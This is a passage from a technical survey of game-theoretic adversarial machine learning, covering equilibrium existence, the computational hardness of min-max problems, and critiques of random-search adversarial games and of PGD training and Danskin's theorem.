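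Other fixed networks do have a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the training inputs 1 and $-1$ have labels 1 and $-1$, and the adversary can move each input by 0.5. The network $2\,\mathrm{relu}(x)-2\,\mathrm{relu}(-x)$ keeps every margin at 1 or more, so its hinge loss is zero under every attack. The learner can't lower the loss and the adversary can't raise it, so any attack paired with this network is a Nash equilibrium.

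Researchers have studied the same problem in generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces artificial samples and a discriminator tries to tell them from real data. In *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) prove that several standard versions have no Nash equilibrium when the generator can't reproduce the data. In one case, the real data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, while the generator can shift or narrow standard normal noise but can't widen it. The generator's best choice is to leave the noise unchanged. The discriminator then gives higher scores to samples further from 0, because real samples tend to lie further out. But if the discriminator stayed fixed, the generator would do better to shift all its samples far from 0. The discriminator would react to the shift, so the pair isn't stable.

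The result depends on the generator being too narrow. Farnia and Ozdaglar show that an equilibrium does exist if the data are narrower than the noise and the generator can't shrink the noise.

They also trained GANs with three standard methods on two image collections for 200,000 generator steps, then froze the discriminator and kept training the generator. In all six cases the generator's objective fell quickly and its images deteriorated, so the generator and discriminator had not been at a Nash equilibrium. The GANs had still produced good images before the discriminator was frozen, and a spam filter could likewise be useful without being part of an equilibrium.

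### Finding the worst input

An equilibrium that exists may still be hard to compute. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. "Fast" here means the running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

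The adversary's problem is already NP-hard for a ReLU network. *Reluplex* (2017) shows that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard but its solutions are easy to check. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes these properties as linear constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. A robustness test, for example, can check whether any input within $\varepsilon$ of a given image gives a wrong class at least as high a score as the right one. An adversary that could always find the exact worst input could perform this check.

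A small construction shows where the difficulty comes from. Subset sum, a classic NP-hard problem, asks whether some of the whole numbers $q_1,\dots,q_n$ add up to a target $S$. Let a network have one input $x_i$ between 0 and 1 for each number, and let its score be

$$\Big|\sum_i q_i x_i-S\Big|+\sum_i\big(x_i-\mathrm{relu}(2x_i-1)\big).$$

Two ReLUs can compute the absolute value. Each term in the second sum is zero when $x_i$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The score therefore reaches zero only if every input is 0 or 1 and the numbers with $x_i=1$ add up to $S$. A spammer who could always find the lowest score could solve subset sum.

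### Finding the leader's best move

The leader's problem can be hard even when the follower's is easy. Robert Jeroslow showed in 1985 that bilevel problems are NP-hard even if every objective and constraint is linear. A linear follower can replace the ReLUs in the construction above. If it maximises $y_i$ subject to $y_i\le x_i$ and $y_i\le1-x_i$, its only best response is the smaller of $x_i$ and $1-x_i$. A leader who minimises $\sum_i y_i$ subject to $\sum_i q_i x_i=S$ can then reach zero exactly when the subset-sum problem has a solution. Convexity makes the follower's response computable and the KKT reformulation correct, but it doesn't make the leader's problem easy. The fast global methods for squared loss depend on that game's special form.

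The leader's problem can be even harder when the costs are polynomials. Bolte and colleagues show that with two polynomials of degree at most five and a follower that chooses from a bounded box, deciding whether the leader's optimal value is below a given number is $\Sigma_2^p$-hard, one level above NP. They use a puzzle in which the leader picks a number from a given range and the follower looks for a subset of a given list that adds up to it. If the list is 1, 2 and 5 and the range is 3 to 4, the leader wins by picking 4, because no subset adds up to 4. Confirming that a pick wins requires ruling out every subset, so even checking a proposed answer can be hard. Confirming that a network will withstand every attack requires the same kind of check.

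Gradient methods can fail even when the follower's objective is strictly convex. For any fixed number of steps, Chen, Xu and Zhang construct a game in which the leader's true objective is the simple quadratic $(x+1)^2/2$, yet a broad class of these methods stays at the starting point $x=0$ throughout. The follower has a long list of variables, and each gradient step carries information from one variable to the next. The leader's loss depends only on the second half of the list, so its gradient stays at zero until the information gets that far. They make the list long enough that this takes more than the fixed number of steps.

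The trouble comes from very low curvature in some directions, which strong convexity would rule out. Chen and colleagues show that a weaker requirement, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, is also enough. For a follower's objective $h$, it requires some $\mu>0$ with

$$\|\nabla h\|^2\ge2\mu\,(h-\min h).$$

The objective may then be nonconvex and have several minima, but its slope can vanish only at a global minimum. Under this requirement and some smoothness conditions, a gradient method brings the slope of the leader's objective below $\epsilon$ in roughly $1/\epsilon^2$ steps. The requirement can be plausible for a learner that retrains, since researchers have used it to analyse neural-network training. It fails for the adversary facing the two-ReLU network at $b=-\tfrac12$, because the adversary's objective is flat at $x=-1$ although the best response is $x=1$.

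### Settling for a local equilibrium

A weaker goal is an approximate local min-max point, which *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) defines as a pair of moves from which neither player can gain $\epsilon$ or more by changing their own move by a distance of at most $\delta$. If the function is smooth and $\delta$ is small enough relative to $\epsilon$, such a point always exists on a closed, bounded, convex set. Without a limit on the distance, it may not exist, and deciding whether it does is NP-hard.

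The local requirement can be very weak. Suppose two players each choose a number between 0 and 1, one choosing $x$ to minimise $(x-y)^2$ and the other choosing $y$ to maximise it. This game has no Nash equilibrium. But with $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.07$, the point $x=y=0.5$ qualifies as a local solution, because the maximiser can gain at most 0.0049 by moving $y$ up to 0.07, even though moving $y$ to 0 or 1 would gain 0.25.

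Even so, Daskalakis and colleagues prove that finding such points is PPAD-complete when the function is neither convex for the minimiser nor concave for the maximiser. PPAD is a class of problems in which a solution must exist because a path with a start in a finite directed graph must also have an end, though the graph may be far too large to follow the path. A PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any in the class, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for one. By contrast, finding an approximate local minimum of a smooth, bounded function is easy, because each gradient step lowers the function by some minimum amount and the process must therefore end. With two players, one lowers the function and the other raises it, so their steps can cycle indefinitely.

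The 2020 proof does not cover adversarial training, because it uses constraints that tie the two players' moves together, and a learner's limits on its weights don't normally depend on the perturbation. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that such constraints make the problem PPAD-hard even for a bilinear function, which is linear in each player's move and would be easy with separate constraints. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) closed the gap by proving PPAD-hardness for players who each choose from their own box.

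Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, find that some difficulty remains even when each player controls a single number. In the worst case, any deterministic algorithm that can only query the function and its gradient needs at least on the order of $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$ queries to find a point that moves by less than $\epsilon$ when both players take a gradient step simultaneously. A hundredfold gain in precision raises this lower bound about tenfold, and the number of queries actually needed may rise faster. They also cite recent work in which the lower bound grows exponentially with the number of variables. The problem is easier if the adversary's problem is concave, because the learner can then compute the worst case efficiently and gradient methods can find a stationary point of its worst-case loss.

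### What hardness means for trained networks

These worst-case results imply that no fast algorithm works for every network unless widely held assumptions in complexity theory are wrong. The networks in the proofs encode problems such as subset sum, and a network trained on images or messages may be much easier to analyse.

Verification gives some evidence of this. Each ReLU is either active or inactive, and once their states are fixed the network is linear. However, 300 ReLUs have about $2\times10^{90}$ combinations of states, too many to check one by one. The algorithm introduced in *Reluplex* solves the linear part first and splits into cases only when it has to. This was enough to prove properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance system made up of 45 networks of 300 ReLUs each. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that in many cases the method needs no splitting. But the aircraft networks are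 tiny by current standards, and an equilibrium also requires that no other weights give a lower worst-case loss, which verifying a network does not show.

Bernasconi and Castiglioni present computational hardness as a fundamental reason why min-max training so often fails in practice. It may be part of the explanation, but the players also cycled in the hinge-loss game with a single message at $x=1.2$, which has an equilibrium simple enough to work out by hand. Cycling during training is therefore not evidence that a particular game is computationally hard.

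Despite this hardness, a learner may still find a network that resists the attacks it is likely to meet, but the network's worst-case loss is difficult to determine. An attack that searches for bad inputs gives only a lower bound on that loss, since a stronger attack might find a worse input. An upper bound requires a proof that covers every allowed perturbation.

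## Random search for an equilibrium with a convolutional network

An adversary that can't compute its best attack on a neural network can try many attacks at random and keep the best one. Chivukula, Liu and colleagues used this approach to extend Liu and Chawla's game to deep learning. As in the original game, the adversary leads by altering the training data, and the learner responds by retraining. But the learner is now a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across every part of an image, and the adversary's search requires only the network's error rate.

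*Adversarial learning games with deep learning models* (2017) introduced the approach on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and claimed that the game ends in a Nash equilibrium. Chivukula and Liu (2019), in *Adversarial Deep Learning Models with Multiple Adversaries*, give the details of a version with more than one adversary. The learner has to tell two digits apart, for example 7 and 9, and an adversary wants its 7s to pass for 9s. The adversary's move $\alpha$ is a pattern of pixel changes that it adds to the images, and its payoff is

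$$J(\alpha,w)=1+\lambda\,(1-\text{recall})-\|\alpha\|.$$

Recall is the share of 7s that the network still recognises, and $\lambda$ sets how much the adversary values errors relative to the size of its changes. The learner's payoff is a constant minus $J$.

As the formula defines it, this game has a simple but useless equilibrium in which the network labels every image a 7. Its recall is then perfect under any attack, so the adversary does best by changing nothing, and neither player can gain by deviating. The experiments avoid this outcome because the network's ordinary training also penalises mistakes on the 9s. But this means that the learner is not minimising $J$, and the players are not playing the constant-sum game that the formula defines.

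### Genetic search and simulated annealing

Chivukula and Liu let each adversary use one of two search methods. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate patterns. To produce the next generation, it favours patterns with high payoffs, swaps patches of pixels between pairs of them, and adds random numbers to some pixels.

Simulated annealing, the random search that Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues also proposed, works on one candidate at a time. Besides every improvement, it accepts a change that lowers the payoff with probability

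$$e^{(J_{\text{new}}-J_{\text{current}})/T},$$

where $T$ is a "temperature" that decreases during the search. A change that lowers the payoff by 1 has a 90% chance of acceptance at $T=10$, 37% at $T=1$, and almost none at $T=0.1$. The search therefore moves around freely at first and later only climbs. It needs neither a gradient nor a convex problem.

Chivukula and Liu start at a temperature of 1,000, multiply it by 0.6 after every 50 candidates, and stop once it drops below 5, after 550 candidates. Even the last temperature they use, about 6, is high for their payoffs. With $\lambda=10$, which is in the range they recommend, a payoff that stays positive lies between 0 and 11, and at that last temperature the search still accepts a drop of 1 with probability 0.85. It behaves much like a random walk that keeps a record of the best point visited. The known convergence guarantees for simulated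 annealing require the temperature to approach zero very slowly.

In the multi-adversary version, five adversaries each play a separate game against the network without interacting, and the learner then retrains on all five attacks together.

Chivukula and Liu measure performance with the F1 score, which combines recall and precision, as in the spam experiments. Averaged over eight pairs of digits, a single genetic adversary reduced the score from 0.89 to 0.58, and retraining raised it to 0.92. With annealing, the average fell from 0.92 to 0.63 and rose to 0.96 after retraining. Chivukula and Liu conclude that attacks by several adversaries are stronger, but five genetic adversaries did less damage to this network than one did, reducing the average only to 0.65.

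The retrained networks did better on attacked digits than the original networks did on clean ones, probably because the original networks were trained too little. They scored near 0.9 on only two digits, whereas convolutional networks routinely classify more than 99% of MNIST digits correctly. Part of the recovery may therefore come from longer training.

### The variational adversary

Changing pixels at random mostly produces noise. In their later game, Chivukula and colleagues instead have the adversary change a compressed description of the image. They use a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks called an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an image into the means and variances of a normal distribution over a latent space, in which each point is a short list of numbers. The decoder turns a point drawn from that distribution back into an image. Training makes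 the decoded images resemble the originals and keeps the distributions close to a standard normal, so a small change in the latent space usually gives another plausible image.

To make 5s pass for 8s, the game proceeds as follows:

1. The learner trains a convolutional network, and the adversary trains an autoencoder on the same images.
2. The adversary encodes both digits and computes the difference between their average encodings. This difference is the change that would turn a typical 5 into a typical 8.
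3. It searches for a smaller change to the means while keeping the variances fixed, and then for a change to the variances while keeping the means fixed. It repeats this alternation until the payoff stops improving.
4. It applies the resulting change to the encodings of all the 5s and decodes them. The 8s stay as they were.
5. The learner retrains on the altered and original images together, and the adversary searches again.

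The adversary's payoff is the share of 5s that the network misses minus a penalty for the size of the change. According to Chivukula and colleagues, the game continues as long as this payoff rises from one round to the next, and the players have reached a Nash equilibrium when it falls.

The paper calls the alternating procedure in the third step "alternating least squares", though neither half solves a least-squares problem. Each half calls a routine named "simulated annealing", but the routine has no temperature. It takes each latent number in turn and moves it by random steps towards the other digit's average for as long as the payoff rises. Once per number, it also continues if the error has risen but the payoff has not. It then returns the single change that helped most.

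A search of this kind can miss an attack that needs two changes at once. Suppose that changing one mean and one variance together would raise the error by 10 percentage points, that neither change alone would affect the error, and that the adversary's payoff is the rise in error minus a penalty of 2 points per change. Making both changes would raise the payoff by 6 points. But the search tests each change separately, and it stops because either one alone lowers the payoff by 2 points.

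Chivukula and colleagues describe the latent space as a convex strategy space. The set of moves is convex, since the average of two latent changes is another latent change. But the payoff is not concave over that set, because each change passes through two neural networks, the decoder and the classifier, before it affects the error.

### Results before and after retraining

Chivukula and colleagues tested the game on seven pairs of MNIST digits and on small celebrity photographs from the VGGFace2 collection. In the face tests, the adversary tried to make the network mistake eight other people for the actor Jackie Chan. The table gives the average error over the pairs, where error is 100% minus the F1 score. The attacked test sets contain both altered and original images.

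| Network | Test images | Error, digits | Error, faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on original images | clean | 2.4% | 14.9% |
| Trained on original images | attacked | 21.6% | 34.5% |
| Trained on fast-gradient examples | attacked | 33.5% | 42.5% |
| Trained on data from the earlier genetic game | attacked | 27.2% | 54.5% |
| Trained on data from the earlier annealing game | attacked | 27.3% | 52.6% |
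| Retrained on this game's attack | attacked | 5.3% | 15.2% |

The fast-gradient examples come from an attack that moves every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the loss. Other baselines, trained on images from two generative adversarial networks or on examples from the DeepFool attack, also had higher average errors than the ordinary network.

The attack works, and retraining removes most of its effect. But the two rows for the earlier games are evidence against the idea that such retraining protects a network in general. Chivukula and Liu had described those games as a way to make a network robust to later manipulation. When the adversary switched to a different search, networks trained on data from those games had higher average errors than a network with no defence.

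The retrained network may be just as specialised, because the final test uses the attack it trained on. The fast-gradient and DeepFool examples were training data for rival networks, and the retrained network was never tested against those attacks. Chivukula and colleagues' statistical tests show that its advantage is unlikely to be chance, but they compare networks under the same attack.

The adversary decodes only the 5s, and autoencoders often blur images slightly, so a retrained network could learn that a blurred digit is a 5. That would lower its error in this test without making it any harder to fool. Decoding the 8s as well would show whether the network had learned this shortcut, but Chivukula and colleagues report no such test.

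### What the word "equilibrium" is worth

The stopping rule can be met in a game that has no equilibrium. In the earlier hinge-loss game with one message at $x=2$, the adversary's payoff falls to 0 once the learner has retrained to a weight of 0.667. The search would stop there and report a Nash equilibrium, although the players would keep cycling if the game continued. Both players already find their exact best response in every round, so a better search would not help.

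With a neural network, the search may also miss attacks that would raise the adversary's payoff. If one candidate in a thousand would raise it, 550 independent random candidates would include no such attack 58% of the time. Annealing does not draw its candidates independently, but it faces the same difficulty when good attacks are rare. A payoff that has stopped rising therefore shows only that the search found nothing better among the candidates it tried.

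A Nash equilibrium also requires the learner to have no better move. In the variational game, the learner's payoff includes a retraining cost for which Chivukula and colleagues give no formula, so nobody can check whether the retrained network is a best response. The adversary is called the leader, but it doesn't anticipate the learner's response, because it judges each candidate against the current network, as in Liu and Chawla's algorithm. Retraining for every candidate, as Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues did, would take a lot of computation with a deep network.

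Neither full paper proves that its algorithm converges to an equilibrium. Chivukula and Liu acknowledge that the result may be only a local optimum for the adversary. The error rate also jumps whenever an image crosses the decision boundary, so existence theorems that require a continuous payoff do not apply.

The printed pseudocode makes the claim harder still to assess:

- In the variational game, play ends when the payoff has risen and the error exceeds 15%, which differs from the rule in the text. The game would then stop just after a successful attack, before the learner had responded.
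- In the 2019 paper, the sign of the stopping test appears reversed, so the search continues only if the payoff has barely changed. The annealing version also has no retraining step inside its loop, although the text describes retraining in every round.

These may be printing errors that were not in the programs. But anyone reproducing the equilibrium would first have to decide which rule to use.

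A direct test would be to run the adversary's search again on the learner's final network, with a larger budget and several random starts. This adaptive attack could easily show that the players had not reached an equilibrium, but it could not prove that they had. Neither paper reports such a test.

### The case for searching anyway

Chivukula and colleagues argue that real attackers rarely know a network's weights, loss function or training procedure, but can often observe its outputs. This is a good reason to avoid gradients. Random search can also use the error rate itself as the payoff. A gradient method needs a smooth substitute, because the error rate is flat except where it jumps.

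Other work also suggests that such attacks are practical. Zhang, Hsieh and Srivastava (2018) helped develop GenAttack, a genetic algorithm that fools image classifiers using only their responses to queries. It succeeded even against networks for ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and needed far fewer queries than earlier black-box methods. But GenAttack only has to find one alteration that fools a fixed network, whereas an equilibrium requires the best alteration and a learner who then has no reason to change the network.

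The adversary in the variational game also knows much more than a typical outsider, such as a spammer with a few test accounts. This adversary trains its autoencoder on the learner's own images and can check the network's error after every small change. A learner testing its own network already has this access, so random search is a reasonable way for it to generate difficult training examples.

### Choosing between two trained networks

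*Mixed Bayesian Stackelberg Strategies for Robust Adversarial Classifiers* (Quadri, 2024) avoids the search over weights by reducing the game to a table. The learner leads and has only two moves, an ordinary network and a version retrained on attacked images. It commits to a mixed strategy, using each network with a certain probability. The game is Bayesian because the adversary may be weak or strong, and the learner knows only how likely each type is. Each type chooses between two strategies. One aims only for errors on attacked images, and the other also counts errors on clean ones.

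Once each combination has a payoff, the learner can compute its best probabilities with a mixed-integer linear program, a standard optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The networks' nonconvexity no longer matters because their weights are fixed. An exact solution is an equilibrium of this small game, but the learner cannot tell from it whether a third network or a different attack would change the answer.

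The experiments use four network designs and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The ordinary networks classify about 94% of clean images correctly. The retrained ones classify only 11% to 35% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Quadri cites earlier adversarial training that reached 89% on the same collection, so the retraining probably went wrong. The mixtures score between 36% and 49%.

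Quadri concludes that mixing is the best option when the learner doesn't know which adversary it will face. The evidence is weak, because the paper compares the mixture with the ordinary network under attack and the retrained network on clean images, the conditions that suit each least. For one design, the retrained network classifies 63% of images correctly under the mildest attack, while the mixture's best score is 44%. The reported attack strengths are also inconsistent. That design's ordinary network has 14% accuracy under an attack at strength 3 but 25% under a supposedly stronger one at strength 5.

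The attacks all use projected gradient descent at preset strengths, and each alters an image to fool one particular network. An adversary that knew the mixture could look for a single alteration that fools both networks. If it found one, choosing between the networks at random would offer little protection.

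## Gradient methods that aim at a local equilibrium

Random search has to try many attacks to find a good one. Someone who knows the network's weights can instead compute a gradient, which gives the best small change to every pixel or weight at once. Most work on adversarial deep learning therefore uses gradients to play the game. A gradient only describes what happens near the current point, so these methods usually aim for a local Stackelberg equilibrium, where the equilibrium conditions need to hold only for small changes in each player's move.

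### Adversarial training as a Stackelberg game

Adversarial training is the most common example. It is the zero-sum game from Gao and colleagues' existence theorem, in which the learner leads and minimises its worst-case loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as $\min_w \mathbb{E}\max_{\delta\in S} L(w,x+\delta,y)$, where $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations. They approximate the inner maximum by projected gradient descent (PGD), which in this case climbs the loss:

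$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(w,x^t,y)\big).$$

Each step moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and $\Pi$ moves any pixel that has passed its limit back to that limit. The learner then takes one gradient step on the weights, treating the attacked images as ordinary training data, and the process repeats with new images.

CIFAR-10 images have colour values from 0 to 255. Mądry and colleagues allow each value to change by up to 8, and train against an attack that takes seven steps of size 2. They compare this with ordinary training and with training against the fast-gradient method from the previous section, which takes a single step of size 8. The table gives the accuracy of the same network design after each kind of training.

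| Training | Clean images | One-step attack | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Against the one-step attack | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Against PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The middle row shows the danger of a poor inner search. The network classifies one-step adversarial examples more accurately than clean images, but it misclassifies every PGD example. Mądry and colleagues explain that the one-step attack produces such a narrow range of examples that the network overfits to them.

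PGD could have the same weakness in a milder form. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended far apart but reached very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that other attacks based only on gradients won't do much better, but acknowledge that isolated perturbations with much higher loss may exist. PGD is therefore a reasonable substitute for a best response in practice, though it isn't guaranteed to find one.

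In 2017, the gap between clean and attacked accuracy was 41.5 percentage points. Larger networks and synthetic training images have since narrowed it. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) reported about 94% accuracy on clean images and about 74% under a stronger set of attacks with the same budget.

### Danskin's theorem

When the learner changes its weights, the best attack changes too, but adversarial training holds the attack fixed while it computes the gradient. Danskin's theorem says when this is legitimate. Let $g(w,\delta)$ be the loss on one image and $\phi(w)=\max_{\delta\in S}g(w,\delta)$ the worst-case loss. Suppose $S$ is compact and the gradient of $g$ in $w$ is continuous in both $w$ and $\delta$. If there is exactly one maximiser $\delta^*$, then

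$$\nabla\phi(w)=\nabla_w\,g(w,\delta^*).$$

For example, let the loss be $g=w\delta-\tfrac12\delta^2$, with $\delta$ between $-10$ and 10. At $w=1$ the best attack is $\delta=1$ and the loss is 0.5. If $w$ rises to 1.1, the old attack gives a loss of 0.6 and the new best attack gives 0.605. Re-optimising the attack adds only 0.005, because the loss is flat in $\delta$ at its maximum.

The theorem doesn't require convexity, but it needs an exact maximiser. If there are several, $\phi$ may have a kink, and the theorem gives only its slope in each direction $h$:

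$$\phi'(w;h)=\max_{\delta\in S^*(w)} h\cdot\nabla_w\,g(w,\delta),$$

where $S^*(w)$ is the set of all best attacks.

For a linear classifier, it is easy to find the exact perturbation that maximises the loss. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) uses the fact that a convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends. With weights $(1,2)$, features $(3,1)$ and a budget of 0.1 per feature, the adversary can move the score of 5 anywhere between 4.7 and 5.3, so the learner only has to compare the loss at those two scores. The worst-case loss is also convex in the weights, because it is a maximum of convex functions. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) uses the resulting worst-case margins to analyse training with the logistic loss. With a network, the score may peak anywhere inside the allowed set, and the worst-case loss is generally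 not convex in the weights.

### Steps that raise the worst-case loss

Mądry and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from Danskin's theorem, claiming that if $\delta$ is any best attack and the gradient of the loss at $\delta$ isn't zero, a step against that gradient lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, give a counterexample in which such a step can raise the worst-case loss at any learning rate.

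This can happen even with a linear classifier. Suppose a spam message has one feature with value 0.5, which the adversary can't change, and another with value 0, which it can change to any $\delta$ between $-1$ and 1. The weights are $u$ and $w$, so the margin is $0.5u+\delta w$, and the learner uses the logistic loss. At $u=w=0$, every attack gives the same loss, 0.693.

If the adversary happens to choose $\delta=1$, the learner receives a message with features $(0.5,\,1)$ and raises both weights. With a learning rate of 0.2, they become 0.05 and 0.1. When the adversary then switches to $\delta=-1$, the margin becomes $0.025-0.1=-0.075$ and the loss rises to 0.731. A smaller step would still raise the loss, because the second weight always lowers the margin four times as much as the first raises it.

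The proof in the 2017 paper shows that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient, then wrongly concludes that it falls in the opposite direction. That conclusion would follow for a smooth function, but at a kink the function can rise in both directions, as $|x|$ does at zero.

In the linear example, the learner still has some protection because the loss is convex in the weights. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states a version of Danskin's theorem for this case, in which the subgradients of the worst-case loss include the gradient at every best attack. A small enough step against a subgradient brings the weights closer to any point with a lower loss, even if the loss rises at first. For example, the point $(10,\,0)$ has a worst-case loss of only 0.007, and the learner's bad step reduced its distance to that point from 10 to about 9.95. With suitably shrinking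 steps, the learner can approach the best possible loss. This argument fails for a network because the slope at one point does not reliably indicate where the points with lower loss are.

Training rarely reaches an exact tie between attacks, but ties matter because the optimum often lies at one, as it did in the hinge-loss game with $x=2$ and the zero-sum two-ReLU game.

Latorre and colleagues propose an update called Danskin's Descent Direction, which takes several best attacks into account. The steepest descent direction is opposite to the shortest weighted average of their gradients. In the spam example, averaging the gradients for $\delta=1$ and $\delta=-1$ cancels the change in $w$ and leaves only the useful increase in $u$. A step with the same learning rate then lowers the loss to 0.681.

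On CIFAR-10, this method improved robustness faster than PGD training early in training, for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a layer that rescales intermediate values). But PGD training still did better for networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain why.

Results on text were less encouraging. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), the method appeared to keep 56.5% accuracy on film reviews under a word-substitution attack. However, the model was so overconfident that small changes barely moved its predicted probabilities, and the attack's search missed substitutions that would have changed its predictions. When the attacker first divided the model's outputs by a constant, accuracy fell to 18.4%, compared with 18.8% for a model without adversarial training.

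### When the attack is not quite the best

The attack is usually only approximately optimal. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) discusses a version of Danskin's theorem for non-smooth networks and warns that the wrong attack can produce a zero gradient and stop training.

The lopsided two-ReLU network from earlier shows how this can happen. Its score is $2-\mathrm{relu}(x-b)-2\,\mathrm{relu}(b-x)$. Let $b=-0.1$, and let the adversary move a spam message up to 0.8 from its starting point at 0. The message starts with a score of 1.9, where the hinge loss is zero and flat. The gradients for the attack and the learner are therefore both zero, so neither the message nor $b$ moves. But at $x=-0.8$, which the adversary can reach, the score is 0.6 and the loss is 0.4. The learner could reduce the worst-case loss to 0.07 by moving $b$ to $-0.27$.

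An attack can also come very close to the maximum loss and still give a bad gradient. In the spam example, if $w$ is 0.01 instead of 0, the losses for $\delta=1$ and $\delta=-1$ differ by only about 0.01, but their gradients push $w$ in opposite directions. *Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) proves a version of Danskin's theorem that uses the whole set of approximate maximisers, but PGD normally finds only one.

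Practitioners often use the gradient from Danskin's theorem even when the theorem's conditions may not hold. *Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions for Robust and Adaptive Energy Forecasting* (2025), for example, acknowledges that its search may not find the unique optimum the theorem requires, but uses the gradient anyway because it tends to be useful.

### Small steps and full retraining

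Danskin's theorem supports small steps by the learner, but if the learner retrains fully against each new attack, the players can cycle, as they did in Liu and Chawla's game. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that alternating best responses may fail to converge for a linear classifier, even though the game has a unique Nash equilibrium whose classifier is robust.

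The spam example illustrates the mechanism if the second feature is changed to 0.1 for spam and $-0.1$ for legitimate mail, and the adversary can shift it by up to 1 for either kind. When the learner gives the feature a positive weight, the adversary moves spam to $-0.9$ and legitimate mail to 0.9. If the learner then retrains fully, the weight becomes negative. The adversary reverses its attack, moving spam to 1.1 and legitimate mail to $-1.1$, and the next retraining makes the weight positive again.

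At equilibrium, the adversary shifts both kinds of mail to 0 and the learner ignores the feature. Small steps keep the weight close to zero, and shrinking the steps over time reduces the remaining oscillation.

### The implicit gradient

When the players' costs are not exact opposites, holding the attack fixed is generally wrong because the learner has to account for how its move changes the attacker's response.

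Let the leader choose $w$ with cost $L(w,z)$, and let $z=r(w)$ be the follower's response, with cost $A(w,z)$. If the response is a smooth, unconstrained minimum, it satisfies $A_z(w,r(w))=0$, where subscripts denote partial derivatives. This equation must continue to hold as $w$ changes, so its own derivative is zero:

$$A_{zw}+A_{zz}\,r'(w)=0,\qquad\text{hence}\qquad r'(w)=-A_{zz}^{-1}A_{zw}.$$

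The chain rule then gives the total derivative of the leader's cost:

$$\frac{dL}{dw}=L_w-L_z\,A_{zz}^{-1}A_{zw}.$$

The Hessian $A_{zz}$ describes how the follower's cost function curves in each direction. In a zero-sum game, $L_z=-A_z=0$ at the follower's optimum, so the second term is zero and only the gradient from Danskin's theorem remains.

The linear classifier from the two-ReLU comparison shows the effect of this term. The adversary minimises $wz+\tfrac12z^2$ and the learner's cost is $(w+\tfrac12)^2+z$. A learner that holds the attack fixed uses the slope $2w+1$ and stops at the Nash equilibrium, $w=-\tfrac12$, where the adversary responds with $z=\tfrac12$ and the learner's cost is 0.5. A learner that uses the total derivative, $2w$, stops at $w=0$, where its cost is 0.25.

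The inverse exists only if the Hessian has no zero eigenvalue. For the point to be a stable minimum, all the eigenvalues should be positive, which means the follower's cost is strongly convex near the response. If some curvature is positive but tiny, a small change in $w$ can move the attack a long way. If $0.0005z^2$ replaces $\tfrac12z^2$, for example, a change of 0.01 in $w$ moves the attack by 10.

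The Hessian can be singular when a network is the follower. The two-weight network introduced at the start fits its training example wherever $uv=1$. At $u=v=1$ the Hessian of its loss is

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 4 and 0. It has no inverse because the weights can slide along the curve without changing the loss. Adding a penalty of $0.005(u^2+v^2)$ raises the smaller eigenvalue at the nearby minimum to 0.02. The formula then works, but it multiplies any push in that direction by 50.

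*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) uses second-order information of this kind in a game where the network is the follower. The adversary adds poisoned examples to the training set and improves them by anticipating how the network's weights will change in response. The attack can work in practice even if the retrained network is not unique or globally optimal, since the adversary only needs it to perform poorly.

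A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, but programs can solve the necessary equations using only Hessian-vector products. The attack budget is a separate difficulty because the best attack on an image often lies on the boundary of $S$, where $A_z$ need not be zero. The simple formula then doesn't apply unless it is modified to account for the active constraints.

### What local convergence guarantees

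Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, use these derivatives to define a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. At such a point,

$$A_z=0,\qquad A_{zz}\succ0,\qquad \frac{dL}{dw}=0,\qquad \frac{d^2L}{dw^2}\succ0,$$

where "$\succ0$" means that the matrix has only positive eigenvalues. The follower is at a strict local minimum, and so is the leader once the follower adjusts.

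Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan independently proposed a similar concept for zero-sum games, the local minimax point. At such a point, the follower can't gain by a small move, and the leader can't gain by one if the follower can then make a small adjustment. Fiez and colleagues treat the two concepts as equivalent for smooth zero-sum games and extend their own to general-sum games.

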